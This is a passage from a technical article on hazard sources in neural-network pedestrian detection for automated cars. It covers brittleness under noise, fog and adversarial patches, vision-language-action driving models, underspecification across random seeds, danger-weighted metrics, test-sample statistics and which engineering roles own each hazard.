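The standard monitors barely helped. They check for unusual images, but a detector can easily miss a small or half-hidden person in an ordinary image. They can also raise an alarm over something new but harmless, such as an odd billboard, and frequent false alarms make a monitor hard to use.

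The new monitor learned from examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. The gain was large on ordinary photographs but smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Averaged over bad weather, cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos, the detector found 34.2% of the people in the images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% for nearest neighbours. These figures exclude rejected images, which a car must also handle, so a team needs to know how often the monitor would make the car slow down or stop.

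In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tried two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One checked for unfamiliar scenes and triggered an emergency stop when a person was lying in the car's path. The other compared the outputs of a camera network and a laser-scanner network. It stopped the car in front of a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network had classified the box as a truck, while the laser-scanner network had not recognised it as a vehicle.

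The tests covered only these staged scenes. Aslam and colleagues had also designed a fallback that detects objects using fixed rules about their shape, but had not yet tested switching to it. Those rules represent pedestrians as cylinders, so a person lying down might not fit them either. After retraining on the recorded scene, the network recognised the lying person and the alarm stopped, as intended. The test did not show whether the network would also recognise other people, in other positions or on other roads.

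### Brittleness

A network is brittle if its output changes even though the meaning of the scene has not. In one example from Abrecht and colleagues, adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person. The network had presumably learned that guitars and people tend to appear together. In traffic, the output more often changes because of light, weather or sensor noise.

#### Noise, blur and other disturbances

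Newer detectors are still sensitive to image degradation. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on artificially degraded images, and all four lost accuracy steadily as the degradation increased. *Differences in Detection* (2026) found that moderate random noise still strongly affected a detector with a backbone designed for robustness.

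Engineers should be careful when they compare such results, because most test collections offer five levels of severity but the levels have no common meaning. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the standard disturbances change an image. On a scale of visible difference where 0 means identical, level 3 of "Gaussian blur" measured 0.40 in one collection and 0.16 in another. Level 1 measured 0.17 and 0 respectively. Five of the 24 disturbances in one collection produced no measurable change at any level, so every network would pass those tests.

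The usual five levels may also stop too early. Becker and colleagues observed that a detector's performance can remain fairly stable up to level 5 and then get much worse. Simulated camera and electronics failures caused abrupt drops in performance that the usual noise and blur tests did not reproduce. A team should therefore measure the strength of each disturbance, increase it until the network fails, and compare the strength at failure with the worst conditions in the ODD.

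#### Flicker between frames

Brittleness also appears across video frames. The network may miss an object in one frame and detect it again in the next, although the scene has hardly changed. This matters because a tracker, the software that links detections across frames, may require several detections in a row before it accepts an object.

Suppose the tracker needs three in a row, and the network detects a pedestrian in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames. The average number of frames until the tracker accepts the pedestrian is

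(1 − p³) / (p³ · (1 − p))

With *p* = 0.9 this takes 3.7 frames, and with *p* = 0.6 it takes 9.1. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres further before it can react with the lower *p*. Real misses are not independent, and a long run of them delays the reaction further.

A score averaged over frames cannot show whether a network misses the same person in frame after frame. A network that misses every pedestrian in one frame out of ten can have the same recall as one that misses one pedestrian in ten for the whole video. A tracker can bridge the isolated gaps, but it cannot recover a person the network never detects. Teams should test on video and record the longest gap in detection for each person.

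#### Physical patches

An adversarial patch exploits the same sensitivity that makes a network vulnerable to noise, but the patch's designer searches for the change that affects the network most. Willers and colleagues consider patches especially relevant to driving because one object in the street can affect many cars, while an attacker would need access to each car to alter its sensor data.

An adversarial patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, which makes it harder to design than a change to a single stored image. Still, a patch that fails in one place is only weak evidence of safety. The team should test with patches made for its own network, and check whether other sensors would prevent the hazardous behaviour if a patch fooled the network.

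### Incomprehensibility

Engineers can read a conventional program and find the line that causes an error. In a neural network, millions of parameters together produce each output, and the features the network extracts from an image often don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Willers and colleagues point out that this hinders standard safety methods such as fault tree analysis and common cause analysis.

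A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and traces it back to failures of individual parts. Engineers then combine the probabilities of those failures. If the camera network and the radar software each miss 0.1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases.

A second perception system adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same conditions as the first. Suppose each system misses 10% of pedestrians in heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time, and none otherwise. Each system then misses one pedestrian in a thousand overall. If the misses were independent, both systems would miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. Because all the misses happen in rain, both miss the same one with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as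 often. Common cause analysis looks for such shared weaknesses. Engineers can examine a circuit for them, but they cannot point to the part of a network that fails in rain.

Causal arguments have the same problem. If engineers knew that a network recognised people by their legs, they could predict that it would miss a wheelchair user whose legs were covered by a blanket. Without that knowledge, they have to find the weakness by testing, and two networks with equal test scores can have different weaknesses. This is why Abrecht and colleagues say that incomprehensibility limits evaluation mostly to statistical tests of a black box.

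Explanation methods have so far helped more with repairing networks than with proving them safe. *Differences in Detection* sorts the errors of two detectors, or of one detector on clean and noisy images, and uses heat maps to show where in an image the network was active in a chosen case. This helps engineers find errors worth investigating. It also unexpectedly revealed objects that the detector missed in clean images but found after noise was added. The heat maps give no rule for predicting the next such case.

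Pathak and colleagues traced the effect of noise through the layers of several detectors and found that the early layers changed most. They used this finding to develop a repair that makes a network about as robust as retraining the whole network does, but trains 96 times fewer parameters. An engineer can use this result and test whether the repair works, but the result does not include the list of separate causes and probabilities that a fault tree needs.

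### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Much of this training needs no human labels. One method hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Sathyam and Li, who work at the robotaxi company Zoox, expect these models to handle rare and unfamiliar situations better than networks built for a single task, but they also list hallucinations and failures on unfamiliar input as open problems.

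A carmaker that adopts such a model did not choose its training data and may be unable to inspect it. Without access, the carmaker cannot search the data for copies of its test images, count the wheelchair users in it or check the labels. One partial remedy is to record new test images after the model has been trained. The model cannot have trained on those images, although it may have trained on older pictures of the same streets.

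A hallucination is an output with no basis in the image, such as a pedestrian reported on an empty road. Ordinary detectors produce such false alarms too, but a model that generates language can add a convincing description, which may make the error harder for a person to spot. Such a model can also wrongly state that a road is clear, which is more dangerous.

### Driving models under sensor noise

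Vision-language-action models take camera images and produce a driving path and a written explanation. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1. They degraded each of 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways. For every scene, the model predicted 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. The average error is the mean distance between these positions and the path the recorded car took. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random changes to the pixels.

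| Condition | Average error (m) | Explanation changed | Path shift above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – | – |
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Darkened image | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

At the highest noise level, the average error rose by only 15%, but the path shifted by more than 5 metres in 70.6% of scenes. Both results can hold because a changed path can end up closer to the recorded one or further from it. The shift is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 positions, so a constant difference of 0.625 metres at every position is enough to give √(64 × 0.625²) = 5 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe such a shift as sufficient to cross several lanes at highway speed, but this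 does not follow from the formula.

#### Explanations as a warning signal

The written explanations gave no sign that the images were poor. In one scene, the model generated the explanation from the clean image that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With heavy noise, it generated an equally confident explanation that nothing critical needed attention.

Changes in the explanation's wording still went with larger path shifts, which averaged 21.8 metres on the combined measure, compared with 4.1 metres when the wording stayed the same. Used as an alarm, a change in wording caught 65% of the shifts above 5 metres and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. But a car has only the degraded image, so it cannot compare its explanation with one for a clean version. Comparing explanations from one moment to the next might work instead, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj have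 not yet tested this.

Six simple image filters brought no statistically significant improvement. They reduced the largest path shifts but increased the small ones. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since any change to the input would tend to make extreme results less extreme. The results still suggest that a car should not filter every image as a precaution.

#### How often and how badly

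In *When and How Severely*, the same researchers (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) asked whether one noise limit could serve for all situations. They set the limit at the highest noise level where the average error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. The limit was level 70, the highest tested, for scenes with stop signals, but only level 50 for lane keeping. Yet when the explanation changed, the path shift fell into the two most severe groups in 11.8% of cases with stop signals, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. They conclude that an ODD should specify both a noise limit and a measure of severity for each situation.

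The higher limit for stop signals is partly a result of the percentage rule. The clean error in those scenes was 2.47 metres, so 15% allows an increase of 0.37 metres. Lane keeping started at 1.31 metres and could rise by only 0.20. The earlier experiment had measured an increase of up to 0.36 metres for stop signals, one of the largest of any situation. The stop signal scenes passed because their clean error was already higher, and a fixed limit in metres could have reversed the order.

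Both experiments used artificial noise and recorded scenes, so the model's path could not affect what happened next, and nobody could count collisions. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds per prediction on a data-centre processor. A car would need a much faster version, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj leave open how robust a quantized or distilled one would be. A carmaker that buys such a model may also be unable to add the usual uncertainty estimates, which require retraining or access to the model's parameters.

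### End-to-end driving without a list of objects

An end-to-end network may produce no list of pedestrians. When it plans a wrong path, engineers therefore cannot easily tell whether it missed a person or detected the person and planned badly. The first fault calls for work on perception and the second for work on planning.

Many of these networks still learn perception as a separate task. The loss of *SafeDrive* (2026), for example, is a weighted sum of six parts:

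L = λ₁L_detection and motion + λ₂L_map + λ₃L_path + three further terms for safety

Engineers can inspect the detection and map outputs much as they would in a conventional system. The weights λ are another design choice, and a higher weight on the path may make detection worse.

A network can output a correct list of objects without using that list to plan its path. The path may instead depend on internal features that the list does not show. Engineers can test this in a simulator by removing a pedestrian who is in the way and checking whether the planned path changes. If it does not, detecting the pedestrian had no effect on the driving.

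## Finding the sources in analysis and evaluation

A network can pass every test and still have a dangerous weakness. The tests may check the wrong requirement, the score may count dangerous and harmless errors alike, or the test set may not include the situation in which the network fails. Abrecht and colleagues list each of these as a hazard source. Leaked test images and wrong labels can also hide weaknesses, but the data audit should already have dealt with them.

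### What people want, specify and build

A car may not do what its developers specified, and the specification may not match what people need. In *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (2019), Stellet and colleagues model these gaps with three overlapping circles, for required, specified and implemented behaviour. Where all three overlap, the car does what its developers specified, and that is also what people need.

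Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, go through the other regions and ask how a team could discover each mismatch. Their circles stand for what is valid, what the developers expect and what the system actually does. Applied to a camera network, the most important regions look like this:

| Mismatch | Example | How it comes to light |
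|---|---|---|
| The network does what the developers expect, but they expect the wrong thing | The specification tells the car to ignore people on the pavement, including a child about to run out | Tests that compare the expected behaviour with what traffic demands |
| The network does something unexpected and dangerous, and a monitor checks the assumption behind it | Developers assume that the camera sees whatever the radar sees, and a monitor compares the two | Minor disagreements, often before anyone is hurt |
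| The same, without a monitor | Nobody compares camera and radar | A serious accident that the developers cannot explain |
| The network does something unexpected but gets the right answer by chance | It recognises stop signs by their position at junctions, not by their design | Perhaps never, because the tests pass |

In the last case, the test results seem to confirm a false belief. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider it much worse than missing evidence. It often arises because developers base the tests and the system on the same simplified picture of the world. If they think of pedestrians as upright people, both the training and the test images will show upright people, and a system with a perfect score may still fail to detect someone who has fallen over.

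Each step of development starts from the result of the one before, so a team can repair an early omission only by going back to the step where it arose. In Nolte and colleagues' example of a hidden pedestrian, the specification left out hidden areas, so nobody would have labelled them and no test would have covered them. To make such gaps easier to find, Poddey and colleagues want developers to write down the assumptions behind every step, provide evidence for each, and keep monitoring them after release. The monitor should not depend on the assumption it checks. For example, a radar can reveal that a camera network overlooks people lying down, but a second camera network trained on the same images would probably overlook them too.

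### Equal scores, different weaknesses

Even a perfect specification would not determine how a trained network behaves. Developers choose the data, the loss and the architecture, but many different networks can fit the same data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks with equally good test scores. These networks may behave differently on images unlike those in the test set.

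The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial parameters. The researchers also adapted 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from the same pretrained version. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies after the ± sign. The altered images are at the highest of five severity levels.

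| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated images their accuracy ranged from about 15% to 25% within two standard deviations of the mean. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images with unusual settings.

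The 50 copies fail in different ways, so poor training data alone cannot explain the failures. Several solutions fit the data, and chance determined which one each copy learned.

A medical experiment by the same researchers is closer to what happens when a carmaker changes its camera. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on a fifth, so testing with only the original cameras could not have revealed the difference.

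These experiments used classifiers and extremely altered images, so the figures do not transfer to a pedestrian detector in light fog. In a driving context, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* that two networks with comparable performance differed significantly in the number of critical situations they failed in. Because they compared two different networks, the result shows that networks with similar scores can have different weaknesses, but not that the seed causes the difference.

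The random seed can affect a network's certified robustness more than its accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how far a program can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's output. Across ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between best and worst. Earlier work with 50 seeds found a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% for ImageNet accuracy.

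Test results apply to one particular set of parameters. A team that retrains the network, even with the same data and settings, should repeat the difficult tests as well as the ordinary one. It can also train several copies and compare them. If they all do equally well in rain but differ widely at dusk, behaviour at dusk depends on chance in training, and more dusk images or an extra term in the loss may fix that.

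When a team trains copies of a model with different random seeds, the copy with the best test result may not do best on other images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a 2023 experiment in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on another. The team should confirm its choice on images it did not use to select the copy.

### What recall and average precision leave out

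Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. To decide whether a detection counts as correct, engineers divide the area where the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. They often require a result of at least 0.5.

A detector that reports even its low-confidence detections has high recall and low precision. Average precision combines the two by going through the detections from most to least confident. Suppose an image shows two pedestrians and the detector reports three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Its precision is 1/1 when it finds the first pedestrian and 2/3 when it finds the second, so its average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. Mean average precision is the average of this value over all classes, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

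None of these scores depends on where the pedestrian is. Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them within the car's braking distance:

| Pedestrians | Total | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within braking distance | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Further away | 9,500 | 9,250 | 250 | 97.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 97% |

A detector's overall recall can be high even when its recall is much lower at close range, where detection matters most. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them near the vehicle. One network finds 450 of the near pedestrians and 9,250 of the others, so its recall is 97% overall but 90% at close range. A second network finds 495 of the near pedestrians and 9,105 of the others, so its overall recall is only 96%. A team that chose by overall recall would pick the first network, even though it misses 50 near pedestrians and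 the second misses 5.

The usual scores can also make a network look less safe than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly has no effect on safety, but it lowers recall as much as missing someone directly in front of the car.

#### The same effect in real data

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) counts the critical pedestrians in the front-camera images of the nuScenes validation set. A pedestrian counted as critical if they were within 20 metres of the car and a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds. Only 159 pedestrians, about 2.1% of the total, met both conditions.

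The researchers trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, with three versions of a loss function. The standard version reduces the weight of examples the network already handles well. The second reduces their weight less, and the third applies this smaller reduction only to pedestrians in danger. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Loss | Average precision | Recall for critical pedestrians |
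|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Standard | 44.1 | 88.1 |
| RetinaNet | Smaller reduction for all | 42.9 | 89.9 |
| RetinaNet | Smaller reduction for those in danger | 44.0 | 90.6 |
| FCOS | Standard | 47.6 | 91.8 |
| FCOS | Smaller reduction for all | 45.7 | 83.0 |
| FCOS | Smaller reduction for those in danger | 47.4 | 95.0 |

With the second loss function, FCOS's average precision fell by 1.9 points, while its recall for critical pedestrians fell by 8.8 points. RetinaNet's average precision also fell, but it became better at finding critical pedestrians. A developer who looked only at average precision would have learned little about how well either detector found critical pedestrians.

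The counts are small, though, and the rise from 91.8% to 95.0% for FCOS came from detecting about five more people. The comparison by danger zone also leaves out false alarms, because a falsely detected pedestrian has no true position or speed. This is a serious gap for FCOS, whose overall precision was about 32% with all three losses. Lyssenko and colleagues recognise that false alarms also matter for safety and leave them to future work.

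### Metrics that account for danger

#### Distance and time to collision

Distance is the simplest way to decide which errors matter. *From Evaluation to Verification* (Lyssenko, 2021) reports that, in simulated scenes, the overlap between predicted and true boxes fell linearly as pedestrians got farther away, and proposes a metric that accounts for distance. But distance doesn't account for movement. A pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h is in much more danger than one the same distance ahead of a car that is just pulling away.

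Time to collision takes movement into account. If a car approaches a standing pedestrian 20 metres away at 10 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds. This calculation assumes constant speeds, so it can underestimate the danger if the car or pedestrian accelerates. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore calculate every place that the car and the pedestrian could reach from their present positions, and take the earliest moment at which the two areas overlap. In their 2022 experiment, this method identified potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector failed even after a tracker had processed its output.

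The method has a blind spot at low speed. A slow car can't get far, so someone standing right beside it may not count as critical, although the car could accelerate. The 2024 version therefore adds distance. For a pedestrian at distance *d*, the distance part is

κ_d = 1 − (d / d_max)²

where *d_max* is the greatest distance that still matters. If *d_max* is 40 metres, a pedestrian at 10 metres gets 0.94 and one at 30 metres gets 0.44. A similar formula gives κ_c for the time to collision, and the combined score is (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3. When the researchers trained FCOS with distance alone, it found just as many critical pedestrians as with the combined score. For some networks, at least in training, the simpler measure may be good enough.

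#### Severity and braking effort

Errors also differ in how severe a collision they could cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a street scene with nine objects. The detector found five and reported no false objects, so its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%. The safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could hit, probably with fatal results. A zero is a clear warning, but one such miss gives the same score as several, so the metric suits a pass-or-fail check better than a comparison between two imperfect networks.

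*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead rates errors by the braking they make necessary. For a standing pedestrian at distance *d*, a car at speed *v* with a reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 · (d − v · t))

A car travelling at 10 m/s with a reaction time of half a second must brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time if the network detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the network doesn't detect them until 12 metres, the car must brake at 7.1 m/s², which is close to full braking on a dry road. At 8 metres it would need 16.7 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. Missed frames can therefore be harmless or fatal, depending on when they occur.

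A second measure rates the unnecessary braking that false alarms cause, which the comparison by danger zone could not do. In one recorded scene, the system tracked a non-existent object about 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. A frame-by-frame count would give 39 false alarms, the same total as for 39 brief ones that no car would react to.

These two measures cover only movement along the car's path. A third covers evasive manoeuvres and uses the areas each vehicle could reach. In one scene its value stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped, so a cautious metric can indicate danger when none remains.

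Most of these metrics concern objects, but a perception error can also make a car leave its lane. *EPSM* (2025) combines a score for objects with an earlier one for lanes. The lane score depends on how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far its estimate deviates to the side, and the speed limit. It also depends on what lies next to the lane, because the same sideways error is more serious beside oncoming traffic than beside an empty hard shoulder.

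#### Checking the metric itself

A safety metric is reliable only if its assumptions about what causes accidents are correct. A team can avoid some of these assumptions by running the car's planning software on both the detected objects and the true ones, then comparing the two plans. But the result then depends on the planner, so the team has to repeat the evaluation when the planner changes.

Liao and colleagues based their metric on simple rules about three-dimensional boxes, which need no planner, and compared it with the collision rate in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. Any team that invents a metric should make a similar comparison, because a metric that does not track collisions gives false reassurance. Nolte and colleagues consider the link between a network's scores and the safety of the whole vehicle an open research problem. ISO/PAS 8800 expects developers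 to have requirements for the vehicle before they start on the network, but does not explain how to derive the network's requirements from them.

Most safety metrics also need labels for the position and speed of every pedestrian, which limits their use. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) uses the apparent motion of pixels between video frames as an additional signal, which helps developers find dangerous missed detections without extra labels.

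Such metrics make sense as a supplement to average precision. Reporting recall for nearby pedestrians, the longest detection gap for each one, and the number of false alarms strong enough to cause braking would have exposed most of the problems above.

### Late outputs

A full evaluation also covers delay, which Sämann and colleagues class separately as a lack of efficiency. Engineers have to measure it on the computer the car will use, with all the other software running, because a detector that takes 30 milliseconds on a data-centre processor may take several times as long in the car.

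*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) divides the total delay into perception time and response time. The car travels further before it acts if the response is slow, while slow perception reduces the number of frames the network processes and so its chances of finding someone.

Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 1.2 seconds before the car has to start braking. A fast network needs 0.1 seconds per frame and finds a pedestrian in 60% of frames. A slow one needs 0.3 seconds and finds one in 80%. If each frame is independent of the others, the chances of missing the pedestrian in every frame are

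fast network: 0.4¹² ≈ 1 in 60,000  
slow network: 0.2⁴ ≈ 1 in 600

The faster, less accurate network appears about a hundred times as safe. But this depends entirely on misses being independent from frame to frame, which *How Does Perception Affect Safety* also assumes. If a network that misses someone in one frame also misses them in every other frame, the fast network misses 40% of pedestrians and the slow one 20%, so the slow one is safer. Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases, so the team has to compare them on video.

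The delay also makes positions out of date. A cyclist riding across the road at 5 m/s moves 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. An evaluation that compares the output with the labels for the original image would miss this error. Comparing the output with where everything is when it arrives is more realistic. The team should report the longest delays as well as the average, because the computer may slow down in crowded scenes, where a quick output matters most.

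### How many tests a rare failure requires

Suppose a network fails with probability *p* each time, and engineers observe *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of *p* that would make it less likely than 5% are implausible, so the highest plausible value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

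p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a team needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

Ordinary test sets are far too small to show that a detector's miss rate is very low. Even if a detector had found all 159 critical pedestrians in the nuScenes images, its miss rate for critical pedestrians could still be as high as 3/159, or 1.9%.

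Video frames are plentiful but not independent. A camera that records ten frames per second collects three million frames in 83 hours. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, and one is always in view, those frames show only 60,000 people. The rule then gives a bound of 1 in 20,000, and a weaker one if many of them were walking in the same street on the same sunny afternoon.

Waiting for rare situations on the road takes even longer. Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 hours of driving and the team wants to show that the network fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. The team needs 300 cases, which means three million hours of driving. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years, and the team would have to start over with every new version of the network.

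### Using hand-picked cases without misreading them

Random driving produces so few rare situations that engineers collect or stage them. Willers and colleagues point out that a test result applies to real traffic only if the test images are a random sample of that traffic, which hand-picked images are not.

Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians in 10,000 ordinary cases and 30% in 1,000 difficult ones. The combined miss rate is 400/11,000, or 3.6%, but this depends on the mix of cases the team chose to test. If difficult cases make up 0.1% of real encounters, the true rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 30% = 1.03%. Even the true rate is a poor guide to safety if the deaths occur in the difficult cases.

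The solution is to keep the two sets apart and report both results. Separate sets can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a situation makes up one in 10,000 encounters, and the team shows with 300 suitable cases that the network fails in fewer than 1% of them. This situation then adds at most one failure per million encounters. Random testing would need millions of trials to show the same thing. The calculation works only if the team knows how common the situation is and the 300 cases are as varied as those on the road, which 300 staged scenes with the same two actors would not be.

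D'Amour and colleagues describe separate tests for groups of people and for changed conditions, as well as tests that change one irrelevant detail in an image and check whether the output changes. This last kind of test needs no assumption about how common the situation is, because the network should give the same answer both times.

Because the network responds to pixels, engineers cannot always tell in advance which scenes will cause errors. Abrecht and colleagues observe that rare cases are not necessarily hard. They add that some cases are too hard for any camera, such as a pedestrian almost completely hidden behind a van. A team should mark these separately in the test set, or it may waste effort on retraining when the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

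Public collections of unusual road scenes, such as Zendel's WildDash, are useful for comparing networks. For the reasons above, a high score on one is not evidence of a low failure rate in traffic. The score also becomes less informative over time, because developers collect training images similar to the published scenes.

Finally, the team can use the Good–Turing estimate from statistics to approximate the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet observed. This chance is roughly the number of kinds observed exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If a random sample of 100,000 encounters includes 40 kinds of situation that each occurred once, about one further encounter in 2,500 will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides situations into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

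### What simulation and search add

In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times and vary one detail at a time. Software can also search for failures, for instance by lowering the sun or moving a pedestrian slightly after each run and keeping the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. This search finds weaknesses that engineers would not have thought to test for.

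A search produces many failures because it looks for them, so the share of failed runs is not the failure rate in traffic. If the simulator chooses situations at random but deliberately picks difficult ones more often, engineers can correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability in traffic / probability in the simulator

Suppose the sun is very low in one in 1,000 real encounters, and the simulator uses a low sun in half of its runs. Each failure with a low sun has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them with a low sun, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 1 in 10. A search that adapts to its earlier results needs a more complicated correction, and many teams may do better to use such a search only to find weaknesses.

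In *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, Damm and Galbas propose a more systematic approach. They want to learn the typical structure of dangerous situations from databases of real traffic and use it to build a catalogue of test scenarios. They sketch the mathematics for this, including statistical methods that would give a level of confidence that a vehicle that passes the tests also keeps danger under control on the road.

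All such calculations depend on the traffic probabilities and on the realism of the simulated images. If a low sun is three times as common as assumed, the true failure rate in the example is three times the estimate, and adding more runs would not correct the error. Three million successful runs can show that failures are rare in the simulation, but they provide no evidence about how the network would handle a pedestrian lying in the road if the simulation never includes one.

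## Assigning each source to people in the organisation

Searching the domain, the data, the network and the evaluation gives a team a list of possible hazard sources. Each source needs someone to work on it and someone to answer for the result. Published research gives only partial guidance on who these people should be.

### Five roles without owners

Abrecht and colleagues name five technical roles that take part in developing safe perception. Companies draw the boundaries differently, but the work usually divides like this:

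- System engineers decide what the vehicle should do, in which conditions and with which sensors.
- Machine-learning (ML) engineers design and train the network.
- Data engineers record images, organise the labelling and prepare the datasets.
- Verification and validation (V&V) engineers test whether the system meets its specification and whether it does what people need.
- Safety engineers analyse hazards and build the safety case.

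Abrecht and colleagues expect their four categories to help the relevant teams act on each source. They also say that recording who has a stake in a source clarifies the interfaces between engineers. But they do not name an owner for any of the fourteen sources, and the categories alone are not enough to identify one. For example, domain mismatch is in the data category, although system engineers usually choose the camera that causes it.

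### When, how and who

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 "AI hazards", its term for the root causes of AI risks, and classifies each along three axes. The list covers AI in general, so it includes topics such as users' privacy as well as familiar ones such as wrong labels.

The first axis is the life cycle stage at which to look for the hazard: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The second axis is the mode, which can be technical, socio-technical or procedural. The third is the level, which can be the system or the application. A system-level hazard concerns the AI software, while an application-level hazard also involves the hardware and the surroundings. For an automated car, the application is the whole vehicle and the roads it drives on.

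| AI hazard | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | All except modelling | Procedural | Application |
| Missing requirements for the hardware | Scoping, deployment, monitoring | Procedural | Application |
| Incorrect data labels | Data | Technical | System |
| Discriminative data bias | Data | Socio-technical | System |
| Inappropriate data splitting | Data | Procedural | System |
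| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Data drift | Monitoring | Technical | System |

The AI developer is mainly responsible for hazards at the system level. Hazards at the application level need a more diverse group that includes domain experts, because a developer alone cannot, for instance, choose a car's computer.

How people check the work depends on the hazard's mode. For a technical hazard, engineers can set a metric and a limit, and software may do the checking. They can detect overfitting, for example, by comparing a network's performance on training and validation images. A socio-technical hazard also has metrics, but people have to judge which ones fit the values at stake. Schnitzer and colleagues see no way to quantify a procedural hazard, which comes from people's decisions. They suggest that whoever made the decisions should document the reasons, and a second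 person should then review whether those reasons are correct and make sense.

A source's mode should not limit what people check. For example, data splitting counts as procedural, but engineers can measure how many test images lie close to a training image. A reviewer who only read the reasons for a split might approve one that leaks data between the training and test sets.

The rule for the level also has weaknesses. It makes the developer mainly responsible for 19 of the 24 hazards. One of the 19 is inadequate planning of performance requirements, so developers could be setting the requirements for their own network. Another is data drift, which appears after release, when the developer may be working on something else.

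#### The process

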